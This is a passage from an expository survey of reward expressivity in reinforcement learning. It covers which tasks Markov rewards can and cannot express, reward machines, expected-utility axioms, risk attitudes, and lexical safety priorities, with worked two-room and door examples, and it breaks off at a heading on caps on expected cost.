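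A discounted sum of bounded rewards is always continuous, because the rewards after step n contribute less and less as n grows. With γ = 0.9, the agent in the example gets its highest return, about 0.55, by moving at the fourth step.

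## What a reward on fixed states cannot express

If an agent can reach every state, a designer can make any single deterministic policy uniquely optimal by penalizing each action that departs from it, without enlarging the states. Difficulties begin when the designer would accept several policies or cares how the other policies rank. To study such cases, Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who decides what she wants and then tries to convey it to a learning agent, Bob, by choosing a reward. Alice may use any Markov reward, including one that depends on actions, but she can't redefine the states.

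### Three kinds of task

Alice can state her task as a set of acceptable policies, which contains one or more deterministic policies. Every policy in the set must then have a higher expected return than every policy outside it. On the stricter reading, which Abel and colleagues treat as standard, the acceptable policies must also have the same expected return as one another.

She can instead give a partial ordering of policies, naming a few excellent ones, some good ones and some to avoid, and leaving the rest unranked. A third option is to order histories of a fixed length. For example, she might prefer histories that reach the goal safely in under thirty steps, followed by those that reach a subgoal in under twenty. The reward must then give higher-ranked histories higher returns.

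Abel and colleagues prove that for each kind of task, some environment has a task of that kind that no Markov reward expresses. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) informally restates this as a claim about every finite environment, which is too strong. In an environment with a single state, a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the others expresses any set of acceptable policies.

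### A different door in each room

The simplest failure comes from changing the two rooms. Suppose a red door and a blue door connect x and y, and the agent must go through one of them at every step. Alice wants it to use the red door from one room and the blue door from the other, but doesn't mind which door it uses from which room. Abel and colleagues call this kind of task XOR, after the logical operation "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true.

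A coin toss decides the starting room, so at every step the agent is equally likely to be in x or y. If it uses door i from x and door j from y, its expected return is

J(i, j) = [R(x, i) + R(y, j)] / (2(1 − γ)).

Each room contributes its own term, and therefore

J(red, blue) + J(blue, red) = J(red, red) + J(blue, blue).

Together, the two policies Alice wants have the same total as the two she doesn't want, so she can't make both wanted policies better than both unwanted ones. If she makes the wanted policies tie for best, the unwanted ones tie with them. A Markov reward can't make the best door in x depend on which door the agent uses in y. Abel and colleagues add that changing the discount factor or transition probabilities wouldn't help.

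The same problem arises for histories. Over two steps starting in x, the return is R(x, i) + γR(y, j), so the returns of the two histories with different doors again add up to the same total as the returns of the two with matching doors.

Adding one step of memory fixes this. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) uses a reward machine that records the last door the agent used and gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent uses the other one. With γ = 0.9, the wanted policies each have a discounted return of 9 and the unwanted ones have a return of 0. Recording the first door and the room where the agent used it would also work, since together they determine the right door at every later step.

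The repair depends on the agent passing through both rooms. If both doors led back into the room the agent had just left, no history would contain a choice from each room. Even if the reward depended on the whole history, the expected return would still be a sum of one term for each starting room, so the same equation would rule out XOR.

Some tasks fail only under the stricter reading of "acceptable". Suppose Alice only wants the agent to use the red door from at least one room, so three of the four policies are acceptable. The stricter reading requires those three to tie, and the equation then forces the fourth to tie as well. The looser reading allows a reward of 1 for each use of the red door, which gives the acceptable policies 10, 5 and 5, and the unacceptable one 0. With memory, the task can also be expressed under the stricter reading, because Alice can give a reward of 1 at each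 step from the second onward unless the last two doors were both blue.

### Always the same direction

A reward on fixed states cannot express Abel and colleagues' task of always going in the same direction, for a similar reason. Suppose the agent moves on a grid of 12 cells and can start in any of them. If always going left, always going right, always going up and always going down are all optimal, then all four actions are optimal in every cell, so every policy is optimal. That includes all 4¹², or about 16.8 million, deterministic policies, some of which go back and forth between two cells forever.

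Alice can't avoid this by giving the four policies different returns. If always going left has a higher return than always going up, then always going up isn't optimal, so changing its action in some single cell improves it. The changed policy isn't one of the four acceptable ones, but it has a higher return than always going up, which is.

A reward can express the task if the state also records the first direction taken, but this turns the 12 cells into 60 states, because each cell needs a version for each of the four first directions and a blank version for the start.

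Adding memory to the state doesn't let a reward distinguish two policies that differ only in a state neither ever reaches, because both produce the same histories. Alice could give every state some chance of being the starting state, but that would change the environment. Of the 17 ways of specifying objectives that Subramani and colleagues compare, only two can distinguish such policies. One directly assigns a number to each policy, and the other directly ranks the policies.

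### Finding a reward or showing that none exists

The algorithms that Abel and colleagues use to construct rewards can also report that no suitable reward exists. They rely on the fact that expected return is a weighted sum of rewards. Let ρ(s,a) be the expected number of times a policy takes action a in state s, with later times discounted. Its expected return is then

Σ ρ(s,a) R(s,a), summed over all states and actions.

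Once the environment and the policy are given, the ρ values are known and only the rewards are unknown. The requirement that one policy beat another is then a linear inequality in the rewards. Linear programming, a standard method for maximizing a quantity subject to such inequalities, can find the rewards that maximize the margin ε by which acceptable policies beat unacceptable ones. If the largest possible margin is above 0, the algorithm returns those rewards, and otherwise no suitable reward exists.

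For the two doors with γ = 0.9, each policy uses its door from x a discounted 5 times and its door from y another 5 times. The program's conditions include these two:

5R(y, blue) ≥ 5R(y, red) + ε, so that (red, blue) beats (red, red)

5R(y, red) ≥ 5R(y, blue) + ε, so that (blue, red) beats (blue, blue)

Adding them gives 0 ≥ 2ε, so the margin can't be positive.

The number of policies can be enormous, but for a set of acceptable policies, the program only has to compare them with policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one state. With four states and three actions, there are 81 deterministic policies, and each differs from 8 others in exactly one state. If two policies are acceptable, the program therefore has to compare them with at most 16 others instead of 79.

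These neighbors are enough because a designer can turn any policy into an optimal one by improving it in one state at a time. If these improvements led from an acceptable policy out of the set, the first policy outside would be an unacceptable neighbor that beats an acceptable policy, which would violate the conditions. So an optimal policy must be in the set. Improving any unacceptable policy until it becomes that optimal policy must produce a neighbor just before entering the set. The unacceptable policy is no better than this neighbor, and every acceptable policy beats the neighbor, so every acceptable policy also beats the unacceptable one.

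When rewards can be any real numbers, the algorithms run in polynomial time, so their running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. If every reward has to be 0 or 1, finding rewards that order policies as required is NP-hard, and nobody knows an efficient method that always works. Each reward can then represent a statement that is true or false. Suppose an action leads to one of three states with equal probability, and Alice requires it to beat an action that always earns 0. At least one of the three states must then have reward 1. Abel and colleagues combine conditions like this to encode a logic puzzle already known to be NP-hard.

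### How often a reward exists

To measure how common these failures are, Abel and colleagues ran their program on 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each data point. The typical environment had four states, three actions and γ = 0.95, and the typical set contained two policies. They varied the numbers of states and actions, the discount factor, the size of the set, the randomness of the transitions, and how much the acceptable policies differed.

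Under nearly all conditions, some sets had no suitable reward. The looser reading of "acceptable" made noticeably more sets expressible than the stricter one. Larger sets were harder to express, and so were sets whose policies differed more. As in the grid, this is because when two policies differ in all four states and both are best in every state, all 16 combinations of their actions are optimal.

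These results show that inexpressible sets also occur outside specially built examples. But the sets were random, so the fractions don't measure how often designers would run into the problem with tasks they actually want. Abel and colleagues also caution that the trends may be specific to the environments they chose.

A second experiment tested whether an agent could learn from a reward that the program had designed. The environment was a four-by-three grid with a wall, a goal and a fire. On 35% of moves, the agent slipped and went at right angles to its chosen direction. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious. Under both, an agent next to the fire chose a direction that couldn't lead into it and relied on slips to make progress.

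Abel and colleagues trained agents with Q-learning for 250 episodes of ten steps each and averaged the results over 50 runs. With the designed reward, the agents quickly learned one of the acceptable policies. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, their policies fell slightly short of matching an acceptable one on average. The designed reward's advantage is expected, because the test measured similarity to the policies used to design it, and Abel and colleagues don't claim that it is the better objective. The result shows that an ordinary learning method can use the program's rewards.

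### One task in several environments

A reward that works in one environment may fail in another, even when the task is the same. Suppose an agent is in one of two rooms, x or y, and can press button A or B. In one building, A keeps it in its current room and B moves it to the other. In a second building, the buttons have the opposite effects. In both buildings, Alice wants the agent to press A in x and B in y.

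In the first building, an agent that does this ends up in x and stays there, so a state-only reward must be higher in x. In the second building, the same presses take it to y, so the reward must be higher in y. Each building has a suitable reward, but no state-only reward works in both. Abel and colleagues use essentially this example to prove that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even when no single reward works in all of them. Their linear program can still search for a shared reward by combining the conditions from every environment.

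The proof applies only to rewards that depend on the state alone. In this example, an action-dependent reward of −1 for each wrong press works in both buildings, and a state-only reward also works once the state records the last room and button. Abel and colleagues suspect that similar conflicts exist for action-dependent rewards but don't prove it.

### Several rewards at once

Another response is to keep the states as they are and use more than one reward. Skalse and Abate find that a single Markov reward can't express most tasks that combine several objectives, most that involve attitudes to risk, or most that concern what the agent could do as well as what it does.

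*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) gives the agent several rewards, each with its own minimum. A policy is acceptable if its expected return on each reward meets that reward's minimum. For XOR, two rewards are enough. Using the red door earns 0 on both, and using the blue door earns 1 on the first and −1 on the second. The minimums are 2 and −8. An agent that always uses red falls below the first minimum, and one that always uses blue falls below the second. The wanted policies earn about 5 and −5, which meets both.

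In Miura's general result, a policy's ρ values are the coordinates of a point. One reward with a minimum divides the space with a flat cut and accepts everything on one side. This fails for XOR because the two acceptable policies have the same midpoint as the two unacceptable ones. Several rewards make several cuts, which together can enclose the acceptable points. Several rewards work whenever no unacceptable point is a weighted average of acceptable ones.

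Deterministic policies always satisfy this condition, as long as no acceptable policy has exactly the same ρ values as an unacceptable one. This excludes distinctions about unreachable states. The number of rewards needed is at most the number of unacceptable policies. This bound has little practical use for the 12-cell grid, where almost all of the 16.8 million policies are unacceptable.

No set of minimums can accept both wanted policies and exclude an agent that tosses a coin to choose a door at each step, because that agent's ρ values are exactly halfway between theirs. The reward that depends on the last door can exclude the coin-tossing agent, because the agent switches doors only half the time.

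### Comparing ways to specify objectives

Subramani and colleagues compare their 17 methods by which policy orderings each can express. They check all 289 ordered pairs of methods, including each method with itself. One method applies a function to the expected return of an ordinary Markov reward. For XOR, they use rewards of 1 and −1, which give the wanted policies returns of 10 and −10 and the unwanted ones 0, and then take the absolute value of the return. The table compares this solution with the two earlier ones at γ = 0.9.

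| Door from x, door from y | Memory of the last door | Miura's two rewards | Absolute value of return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, blue | 9 | 5 and −5 (accepted) | 10 |
| Blue, red | 9 | 5 and −5 (accepted) | 10 |
| Red, red | 0 | 0 and 0 (rejected) | 0 |
| Blue, blue | 0 | 10 and −10 (rejected) | 0 |
| Coin toss at each step | 4.5 | 5 and −5 (accepted) | 0 |

A bonus for randomness doesn't solve XOR, even though it can make a random policy uniquely optimal. The bonus depends only on the agent's action probabilities in its current room, so the expected return is still a sum of one term per room.

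Most of these comparisons cover only policies based on the current state, and policies with memory can change the result. An agent that tosses a coin once to choose its first door and then alternates has the same ρ values as an agent that tosses a coin at every step, so no method based only on ρ can tell them apart. Under the reward that depends on the previous door, the first agent gets 9 and the second gets 4.5.

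With a reward machine, the designer can still express every ordering she could express before, because a machine with only one state is an ordinary Markov reward. But a reward machine has finite memory, and there are some orderings it cannot express. Suppose the agent can leave x through a one-way door, and Alice considers every policy with any chance of leaving equally bad, and worse than never leaving. A reward machine would have to give all the policies that might leave the same discounted return, below that of never leaving. No reward machine can do this, because a policy with a tiny enough chance of leaving at each step has almost the same return as one that never leaves.

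Average reward per step over an unlimited future can express it. An agent with any fixed chance of leaving x at each step is sure to leave eventually, and the time it spent there then makes no difference to the average. For the same reason, average reward can't distinguish policies that differ only in their first few steps, although discounted reward can. Abel and Ho's survey of ways to represent goals lists average reward as more expressive than Markov reward, but on Subramani and colleagues' definitions, neither can express everything the other can.

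## Which preferences over histories a scalar reward can represent

If a designer can choose states that record the full history, they can write any utility function on finite histories as a sum of rewards.

### Turning a utility into rewards

Let U(h) be the utility of a history h, and let hₜ be the history after t steps. The reward for step t is the change in utility:

r(hₜ) = U(hₜ) − U(hₜ₋₁).

In the sum of these rewards, each intermediate utility is added once and subtracted once, so they all cancel. The sum is the final utility minus U(h₀), and the agent can't affect U(h₀).

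Suppose Alice wants the two-room agent to move exactly twice in three steps. Let U be 10 for any history with exactly two moves so far, and 0 otherwise.

| Actions | Utility after each step | Rewards | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move, move, move | 0, 10, 0 | 0, 10, −10 | 0 |
| Move, move, stay | 0, 10, 10 | 0, 10, 0 | 10 |
| Move, stay, move | 0, 0, 10 | 0, 0, 10 | 10 |

A move at the third step earns −10 in the first row and 10 in the last, because the reward depends on what came before.

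The cancellation is exact only without discounting, as *Stochastic Dynamics on Persistence Diagram Space via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out for rewards of this kind. With γ = 0.9, the return for three moves would be 9 − 8.1 = 0.9 instead of 0. Dividing each reward by the discount that applies to it restores the original sums.

So saying that Alice's goal is a sum of rewards adds nothing to saying that she has a utility function, unless we limit what each reward can depend on. Bowling and colleagues give the same construction and note that computing the reward can require remembering the complete history.

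### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

The construction must start from a utility function. Alice may not have one, because she has to compare lotteries (probability distributions over histories) as well as single histories. A policy produces a lottery when chance plays a part.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern found four conditions under which expected utility represents a person's preferences. Below, A ≿ B means lottery A is at least as good as B, and A ∼ B means they are equally good. The lottery pA + (1 − p)C gives A with probability p and C otherwise.

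| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A ≿ B or B ≿ A | Alice can compare any two lotteries. |
| Transitivity | If A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C | Her preferences don't go in circles. |
| Independence | A ≿ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≿ pB + (1 − p)C, for 0 < p < 1 | Mixing both options with the same third lottery doesn't change which is better. |
| Continuity | If A ≿ B ≿ C, then pA + (1 − p)C ∼ B for some p from 0 to 1 | Some mixture of the best and worst is exactly as good as the middle option. |

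Completeness allows someone to be indifferent between two options but not to have no view on how they compare, and philosophers dispute whether rationality requires completeness. Continuity fails for someone with lexical priorities, who would accept no risk to the first criterion for any gain on the second.

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) explains independence with a coin toss. Suppose a coin has already landed, but Alice hasn't seen it. Heads gives her C regardless of her choice, and tails gives her the option she chose. Her choice matters only if the coin landed tails, so she should choose as if she knew it had landed tails.

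The four axioms hold if and only if there is a utility function on histories whose expected value ranks all lotteries as Alice does. One such function assigns 1 to the best history and 0 to the worst. It assigns 0.3 to a history if Alice is indifferent between that history and a lottery with a 30% chance of the best history and a 70% chance of the worst. Every other such function can be obtained by multiplying this one by a positive number and adding a constant.

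Memory can't repair a failure of these axioms. If no utility function on histories represents Alice's preferences, there is nothing to divide into rewards.

### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a numerical signal. Bowling and colleagues worked out which preferences make this true for Markov rewards, building on two earlier papers.

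Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, questioned the fixed discount factor. In his example, an agent walks along a cliff forever on a low path (utility 100), a middle path (0) or a high path (50). It can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back. Pitis also assigned utilities to several routes with jumps. In a three-state MDP with a fixed discount, rewards that match the utilities of the high path and these routes give the low path a utility of −30 instead of 100 and the middle path −20 instead of 0, which reverses the order of the two paths.

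He added three axioms to the usual four. One of them, dynamic consistency, requires that taking an action not change how the agent ranks plans for what follows it. From these axioms he derived a reward with a discount factor that depends on the state and action. This factor can exceed 1, as long as later steps are eventually discounted. A fixed discount factor can still give the optimal policy its correct utility, but it can give other policies the wrong utility.

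Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh obtained a similar formula from a single extra condition, memorylessness, which says that the past doesn't affect how Alice ranks possible futures. Let t be one transition, and let t·L be the lottery in which t happens first and L follows. By memorylessness, u(L) and u(t·L) rank all futures L in the same way. Two expected-utility functions that do this can differ only by a positive multiple and a constant, so

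u(t·L) = r(t) + m(t)u(L).

Each transition therefore needs two numbers, a reward and a multiplier. A stronger condition makes every multiplier 1, so the utility of a history is the plain sum of its rewards. A still stronger condition requires that only the starting and final states matter. This holds in chess but not in gymnastics, where the score depends on the whole routine. Once the state records the full history, every utility function on histories meets even this condition, because the final state contains that history.

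Bowling and colleagues' own condition, temporal γ-indifference, covers both plain sums and discounted ones. In terms of utility, it says that

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)], with γ(t) between 0 and 1.

Putting t in front of both lotteries multiplies the strength of Alice's preference between them by γ(t). Because the axiom is supposed to concern preferences alone, Bowling and colleagues state it as indifference between two lotteries:

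[1/(1 + γ(t))](t·A) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))]B ∼ [1/(1 + γ(t))](t·B) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))]A.

Their theorem says that preferences satisfy this condition and the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms if and only if there is a Markov reward r and a discount γ such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

The formula follows if B is the empty history, with utility 0, and r(t) is the utility of the single transition t. A constant γ below 1 gives the usual discounted return, and γ = 1 gives total or average reward.

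Alice's wish for exactly two moves violates the condition. One move has utility 0 and two moves have utility 10. Adding a move to the front of each gives two moves and three moves, with utilities 10 and 0. The preference has reversed, so γ would have to be −1. Her wish for a different door in each room violates the condition in the same way, since using the blue door next is better after red and worse after blue.

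If the state also records the number of moves so far, the second and third moves are different transitions and can have different rewards, so the condition holds. Enlarging the state can fix a failure of the fifth axiom, but not of the first four.

### Attitudes to risk

Skalse and Abate compare a certain return of 5 with an even chance of 11 or 0. The gamble has the higher average, 5.5, but many people would choose the certain 5. Economists usually model such caution with a concave utility function, under which each additional unit of return is worth less than the one before. The square root, for example, gives the certain option a utility of 2.24 and the gamble an expected utility of 1.66.

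This preference satisfies independence, since it maximizes the expected value of a function of the history. But the right choice can depend on how much the agent has already collected. Ignoring discounting, the expected gains in utility are:

| Total so far | Certain 5 | Even chance of 11 or 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.24 | 1.66 |
| 100 | 0.247 | 0.268 |

An agent with a total of 100 should take the gamble. It can't make this distinction if its state leaves out the total.

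Skalse and Abate prove that, for fixed states and a fixed discount of at least 0.5, if two Markov rewards rank all conceivable histories identically, their returns differ only by a positive scale factor and an added constant. So, apart from trivial cases, no Markov reward's return is the square root of another's.

They note an exception for tree-shaped environments, in which the agent never returns to an earlier state. Recording the full history in the state gives any environment this shape. They give the exception little weight, because constructing the reward would take detailed knowledge of the environment, and the reward wouldn't carry over to another one. This objection is weaker if the state stores the running total W of past rewards, because a step with original reward r then gets the new reward √(W + r) − √W in any environment.

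Exponential utility needs no running total if the discount can vary. For an undiscounted return, let r be the next reward and G the return that follows. Then

1 − e^(−α(r + G)) = (1 − e^(−αr)) + e^(−αr)(1 − e^(−αG)),

where α sets the degree of caution. The right-hand side is a reward plus a multiple of the utility of what follows, as in Bowling and colleagues' theorem. If r is never negative, the multiplier e^(−αr) lies between 0 and 1. Skalse and Abate find exponential utility inexpressible because they hold the discount fixed.

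With ordinary discounting, a running total of past rewards has to be on the same scale as future rewards. In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) use a running total called stock. After each step, the agent adds the new reward to its stock and divides the sum by γ. They trained a single agent with this memory to play the video game Pong, and it could achieve different scores that they specified through the stock.

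A dislike of variance is different, because it can violate independence. Suppose Alice scores a lottery by its mean return minus one fifth of its variance:

| Lottery | Mean | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 for certain | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 8 for certain | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Even chance of 10 or 0 | 5 | 25 | 0 |
| Even chance of 8 or 0 | 4 | 16 | 0.8 |

She prefers 10 to 8, but prefers an even chance of 8 to an even chance of 10. No utility function on histories can reproduce this, however much the state records. (A quadratic utility, x − αx², does rank lotteries by variance, but only among lotteries with the same mean.)

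Bowling and colleagues discuss an agent that receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses a second 0 or 1. If the penalty on variance is large enough, its best policy is to choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. Enlarging the state, which they say overcomes the problem, allows a reward to select this policy but not to reproduce Alice's whole ranking.

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Its policy is scored by the mean of the total minus three times the variance. Always choosing the opposite of the first reward scores 1, and always choosing 1 scores 0.75. Choosing 1 after receiving 0, and tossing a coin after receiving 1, scores about 0.69. Under any reward on histories, this third policy's expected return would be halfway between the other two, so no such reward can rank it below both,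 as this score does.

### What the agent could have done

Some instructions concern what could happen as well as what does happen. Skalse and Abate give the example "you should always be *able* to return to the start state", which doesn't require the agent to ever return. They call such tasks modal. A modal reward depends on the environment's transition probabilities as well as on the state and action.

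For any one environment, some ordinary reward provably gives the same policy ordering as the modal reward. But no single ordinary reward does so in every environment, unless the modal reward's dependence on the transition probabilities doesn't affect the ordering.

Adding memory of the past to the state doesn't let a reward represent the instruction to stay able to return to the starting point. Suppose an agent starts in x, moves to y and remains there. In one building the door from y back to x still opens, and in another it has locked behind the agent. The histories are identical, but only the second agent has broken the instruction. The two cases would differ if the state included a map showing which doors lock.

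A related problem is that a history in which the agent took a risk and was lucky doesn't show how it would have behaved if it had been unlucky. Pitis (2019) avoided this problem by defining preferences over pairs of a state and a policy.

Skalse and Abate argue that modal tasks have practical uses. If a simulation underestimates some danger, an agent trained to avoid states from which it could quickly reach an unsafe one may be safer in the real world than an agent trained to avoid only the unsafe states.

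### Objectives other than a sum

*Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the states and rewards fixed and changes how the rewards are combined. The options include the highest reward, the lowest, the mean, and the Sharpe ratio, a financial measure of average reward relative to its variability. The method works backward from the end of a history. For example, the highest reward is the larger of the current reward and the highest later one. For the mean, the method tracks the sum and the number of steps.

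In tests of several such objectives on a simulated lunar lander, maximizing the highest reward led to aggressive thrusting and could cause hard landings. When the objective was the discounted sum minus the variance, the lander stayed in the air until the mission ended, because good and bad landings both brought large rewards that increased the variance.

This variance is between the rewards within one history, not between the returns of different histories, so it is a function of the history, and a designer can turn it into a sum by adding enough memory to the states. The same is true of the highest reward, if each step earns the increase in the maximum so far. The advantage of Tang and colleagues' approach is that it doesn't enlarge the states.

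Chance makes this harder. Suppose the agent wants to maximize the expected value of its highest reward and can choose between a certain reward of 4 and a 30% chance of 10. If its best reward so far is 0, the certain 4 is better, with an expected maximum of 4 against 3. If its best so far is 5, the gamble is better, with an expected maximum of 6.5 against 5, so the agent needs to remember its best reward. Tang and colleagues extend their equations to random environments but leave a full study of the difficulties to later work.

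Other objectives can't be written as sums of rewards even with full memory, because they depend on averages across histories. *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (2026) and *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) study utilities that depend on how often a policy visits each state and takes each action. Such objectives include visiting everything as evenly as possible and matching the frequencies of a policy to be imitated.

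In the two rooms, an agent could toss a coin once to decide whether to stay in x forever or in y forever. On average, it spends equal time in each room, so an objective that rewards even coverage ranks the coin toss above either plan alone. Expected utility can't produce this ranking, because a mixture of two plans never has higher expected utility than the better of the two. If Alice instead wanted each history to be balanced, adding memory to the state would be enough for a reward to represent her preference. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) notes that standard dynamic programming may not solve objectives based on average frequencies, although methods that adjust the policy directly can still apply.

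The bonus for randomness, which can make a random policy uniquely optimal, also conflicts with independence. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) proposes applying independence to chance events in the environment but not to the agent's own choices. It adds conditions on how the agent chooses, including that the relative probability of two actions depends only on the difference in their values. These conditions imply that the agent takes action a in state s with probability proportional to e^(βQ(s,a)), where Q(s,a) is the action's value and β sets how strongly the agent favors higher-valued actions.

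They also determine the value of having a choice. If three actions are each worth 10 and β = 1, the choice among them is worth 10 + log 3, or about 11.1. A lottery that imposed one of them at random would be worth 10. Pitis interprets the difference as the value of keeping the ability to choose, and lets the designer decide whether an agent should value that.

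## Hard constraints and lexical priorities

A designer might give safety lexical priority over output, meaning that no amount of extra output justifies any added risk of injuring someone. The term comes from dictionaries, which order words by their first letter and use the second only to break ties.

Suppose the door between the two rooms can crush someone's hand. Alice still wants the agent to move, but she prefers whichever policy has the lower chance of injury and counts moves only when those chances are exactly equal.

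### Why one number isn't enough

Alice prefers ten moves without injury to standing still without injury, and she prefers both to an injury. The continuity axiom requires some mixture of ten safe moves and an injury to be exactly as good to her as standing still. No such mixture exists, because she ranks any mixture with a chance of injury below standing still, and a mixture with no chance of injury is just ten safe moves, which she prefers to standing still.

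So ranking lotteries by expected utility can't reproduce Alice's ranking, whatever the utility function. No other real-valued function can represent it either, by an argument usually credited to the economist Gérard Debreu (1954). For each chance of injury p below 1, consider two lotteries that both lead to injury with probability p. If nobody is injured, one gives ten moves and the other gives none. Any function that represents Alice's ranking must assign the lottery with ten moves a higher number, so there is a gap between the two numbers. Gaps for different values of p can't overlap, because both lotteries with a lower p beat both lotteries with a higher p. Each gap therefore contains a fraction that no other gap contains, which would require at least as many fractions as values of p. That is impossible, because fractions can be numbered one after another and the real numbers between 0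 and 1 can't.

In 1954 Melvin Hausner worked out what remains of expected utility without continuity. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) states his theorem that preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence if and only if lists of numbers can represent them. Each outcome has a list of the same length, and a lottery's list is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' lists. The first entry where two lotteries' lists differ determines which lottery is preferred. If the lists have only one entry, this is ordinary expected utility.

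Alice's lists need two entries, one for safety and one for moves. An injury is (−1, 0), and a safe history with n moves is (0, n). A 10% chance of injury and a 90% chance of ten moves has an expected value of (−0.1, 9), which ranks below standing still at (0, 0).

The numbers in the lists aren't unique, because Alice can rescale the entries or add any multiple of the safety entry to the moves entry without changing her ranking. If she adds 500 times the safety entry, an injury becomes (−1, −500), but moves still count only when safety is equal. Adding even a millionth of the moves entry to the safety entry would change the ranking, because enough moves could then make up for an injury.

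### Lexicographic MDPs

Hausner's theorem doesn't determine how long the lists must be. Shakerinava and colleagues found a condition, which they call Safety First, that requires exactly two entries. It applies when one outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every lottery without it. They also assume that continuity holds among the safe lotteries and that at least two safe outcomes differ in value. If all safe outcomes were equally good, the probability of safety would be enough to rank every lottery.

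Under these assumptions, each safe outcome has the list (0, u), where u is its ordinary utility, and the unsafe outcome has the list (−1, 0). A lottery's first entry, for safety, is therefore its probability of safety minus 1. Its second entry, for reward, is its expected utility, with the unsafe outcome counted as 0.

To get rewards for single steps, Shakerinava and colleagues add the memorylessness condition from Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's earlier paper. Let e be an ordinary event and τ the history that follows it. If τ has safety entry s(τ) and reward entry v(τ), then

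s(e·τ) = s(τ)

v(e·τ) = (1 + s(τ)) r(e) + γ(e) v(τ).

An unsafe event has the list (−1, 0), whatever comes after it. The same formulas apply if τ is a lottery, and 1 + s(τ) is then the probability that the future is safe. An injury therefore cancels the rewards that came before it and those that would have come after. Suppose the agent earns 1 for a safe move now, and its next move has a 10% chance of causing an injury and otherwise earns 1. Without discounting, the next move alone has the list (−0.1, 0.9). Both moves together have the list (−0.1, 1.8), where 1.8 is the expected reward from a 90% chance of earning 2.

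With more than two criteria, each event has a list of rewards and a matrix of multipliers. The matrix lets a more important criterion affect a less important one, but not the reverse. Shakerinava and colleagues note that earlier work on lexical priorities in reinforcement learning typically gave each criterion its own multiplier and did not let one criterion affect another.

Optimal policies keep most of their familiar properties under lexical priorities. In an ordinary finite MDP, some deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal from every starting state. Shakerinava and colleagues prove the same for finite lexicographic MDPs, so this property doesn't depend on continuity. A policy is optimal from every starting state if and only if it always takes actions with the lexically highest Q*, where Q*(s,a) is the best list available to an agent that takes action a in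 state s.

The proof assumes that each criterion's own multiplier is below 1, like an ordinary discount factor. But the injury formula sets the multiplier on safety to 1, because a later injury is as bad as an earlier one, so the theorem doesn't directly cover it when a task has no time limit. For a task with a fixed number of steps, a designer can include the number of remaining steps in the state and reach the same conclusion by working backward from the end.

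### Replacing the priority with a large penalty

In a single finite environment, an ordinary reward with a large enough penalty for violations can select the same policy as a lexical priority on avoiding them. Let C(π) be policy π's expected discounted number of violations, and let J(π) be its expected return from everything else. There are only finitely many deterministic policies based on the current state. If they all have the same C, any penalty will do. Otherwise, let δ be the gap between the two lowest distinct values of C, and let D be the gap between the highest and lowest values of J. Any penalty per violation greater than D/δ is then large enough.

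Now subtract M from the reward for each violation, so that π scores J(π) − M·C(π), and choose M greater than D/δ. Compare the lexically best policy with any other:

- A policy with more violations has at least δ more. It loses at least Mδ, and it can gain at most D, which is less.
- A policy with equally few violations incurs the same total penalty, so the higher J wins.

The lexically best policy therefore has the highest score among these policies. An ordinary reward always has an optimal policy of this kind, so no random or history-dependent policy can score higher.

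This doesn't contradict Debreu's argument, which requires a ranking of infinitely many lotteries. But if Alice wants to rank random policies too, no finite penalty is enough. Suppose the agent chooses once between standing still for a reward of 0, moving safely for a reward of 1, and slamming the door, which is certain to injure someone. With a penalty of 1,000, an agent that moves safely but slams the door one time in 10,000 scores about 0.9, so it beats an agent that stands still, which Alice ranks higher. Raising the penalty to 100,000 corrects this case, but an agent that slams the door one time in a million then scores about 0.9. With either penalty, the top-scoring policy is the one Alice wants, but some policies below it are misranked, which matters if training doesn't find the best policy.

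A penalty that works in one environment can fail in another. Suppose an action earns a reward of 1 and carries a violation risk of 0.0005. With a penalty of 1,000, the expected penalty is 0.5, so the agent accepts the risk for an expected net gain of 0.5. A penalty above 2,000 would prevent this, but the agent would still accept a small enough risk in another environment. Since risks can be arbitrarily small, no finite penalty works in every environment.

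Discounting creates a different problem if Alice cares equally about injuries whenever they happen. Compare a policy that has an even chance of causing an injury immediately with one that is certain to cause an injury after 100 steps. Alice prefers the even chance. With γ = 0.9, the expected discounted number of injuries is 0.5 for the immediate risk and about 0.00003 for the certain injury, so the policy that is certain to injure someone gets the higher reward however large the penalty is. To avoid this, Alice has to stop discounting, or record the time in the state and raise the penalty for later injuries.

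An infinite penalty avoids the problem of choosing M, but it makes all risky policies tie. *How to Model Lexical Priority* (Smith, 2025) describes a doctor whose patient will die without treatment. Three drugs can cure the disease, but their chances of killing the patient are 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001. If a death has a utility of minus infinity, so does any positive chance of one. All three drugs then have the same expected utility, and the doctor may give any of them. With lists, the safety entries are −0.2, −0.01 and −0.00000001, so the doctor must give the safest drug.

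### Caps on expected cost

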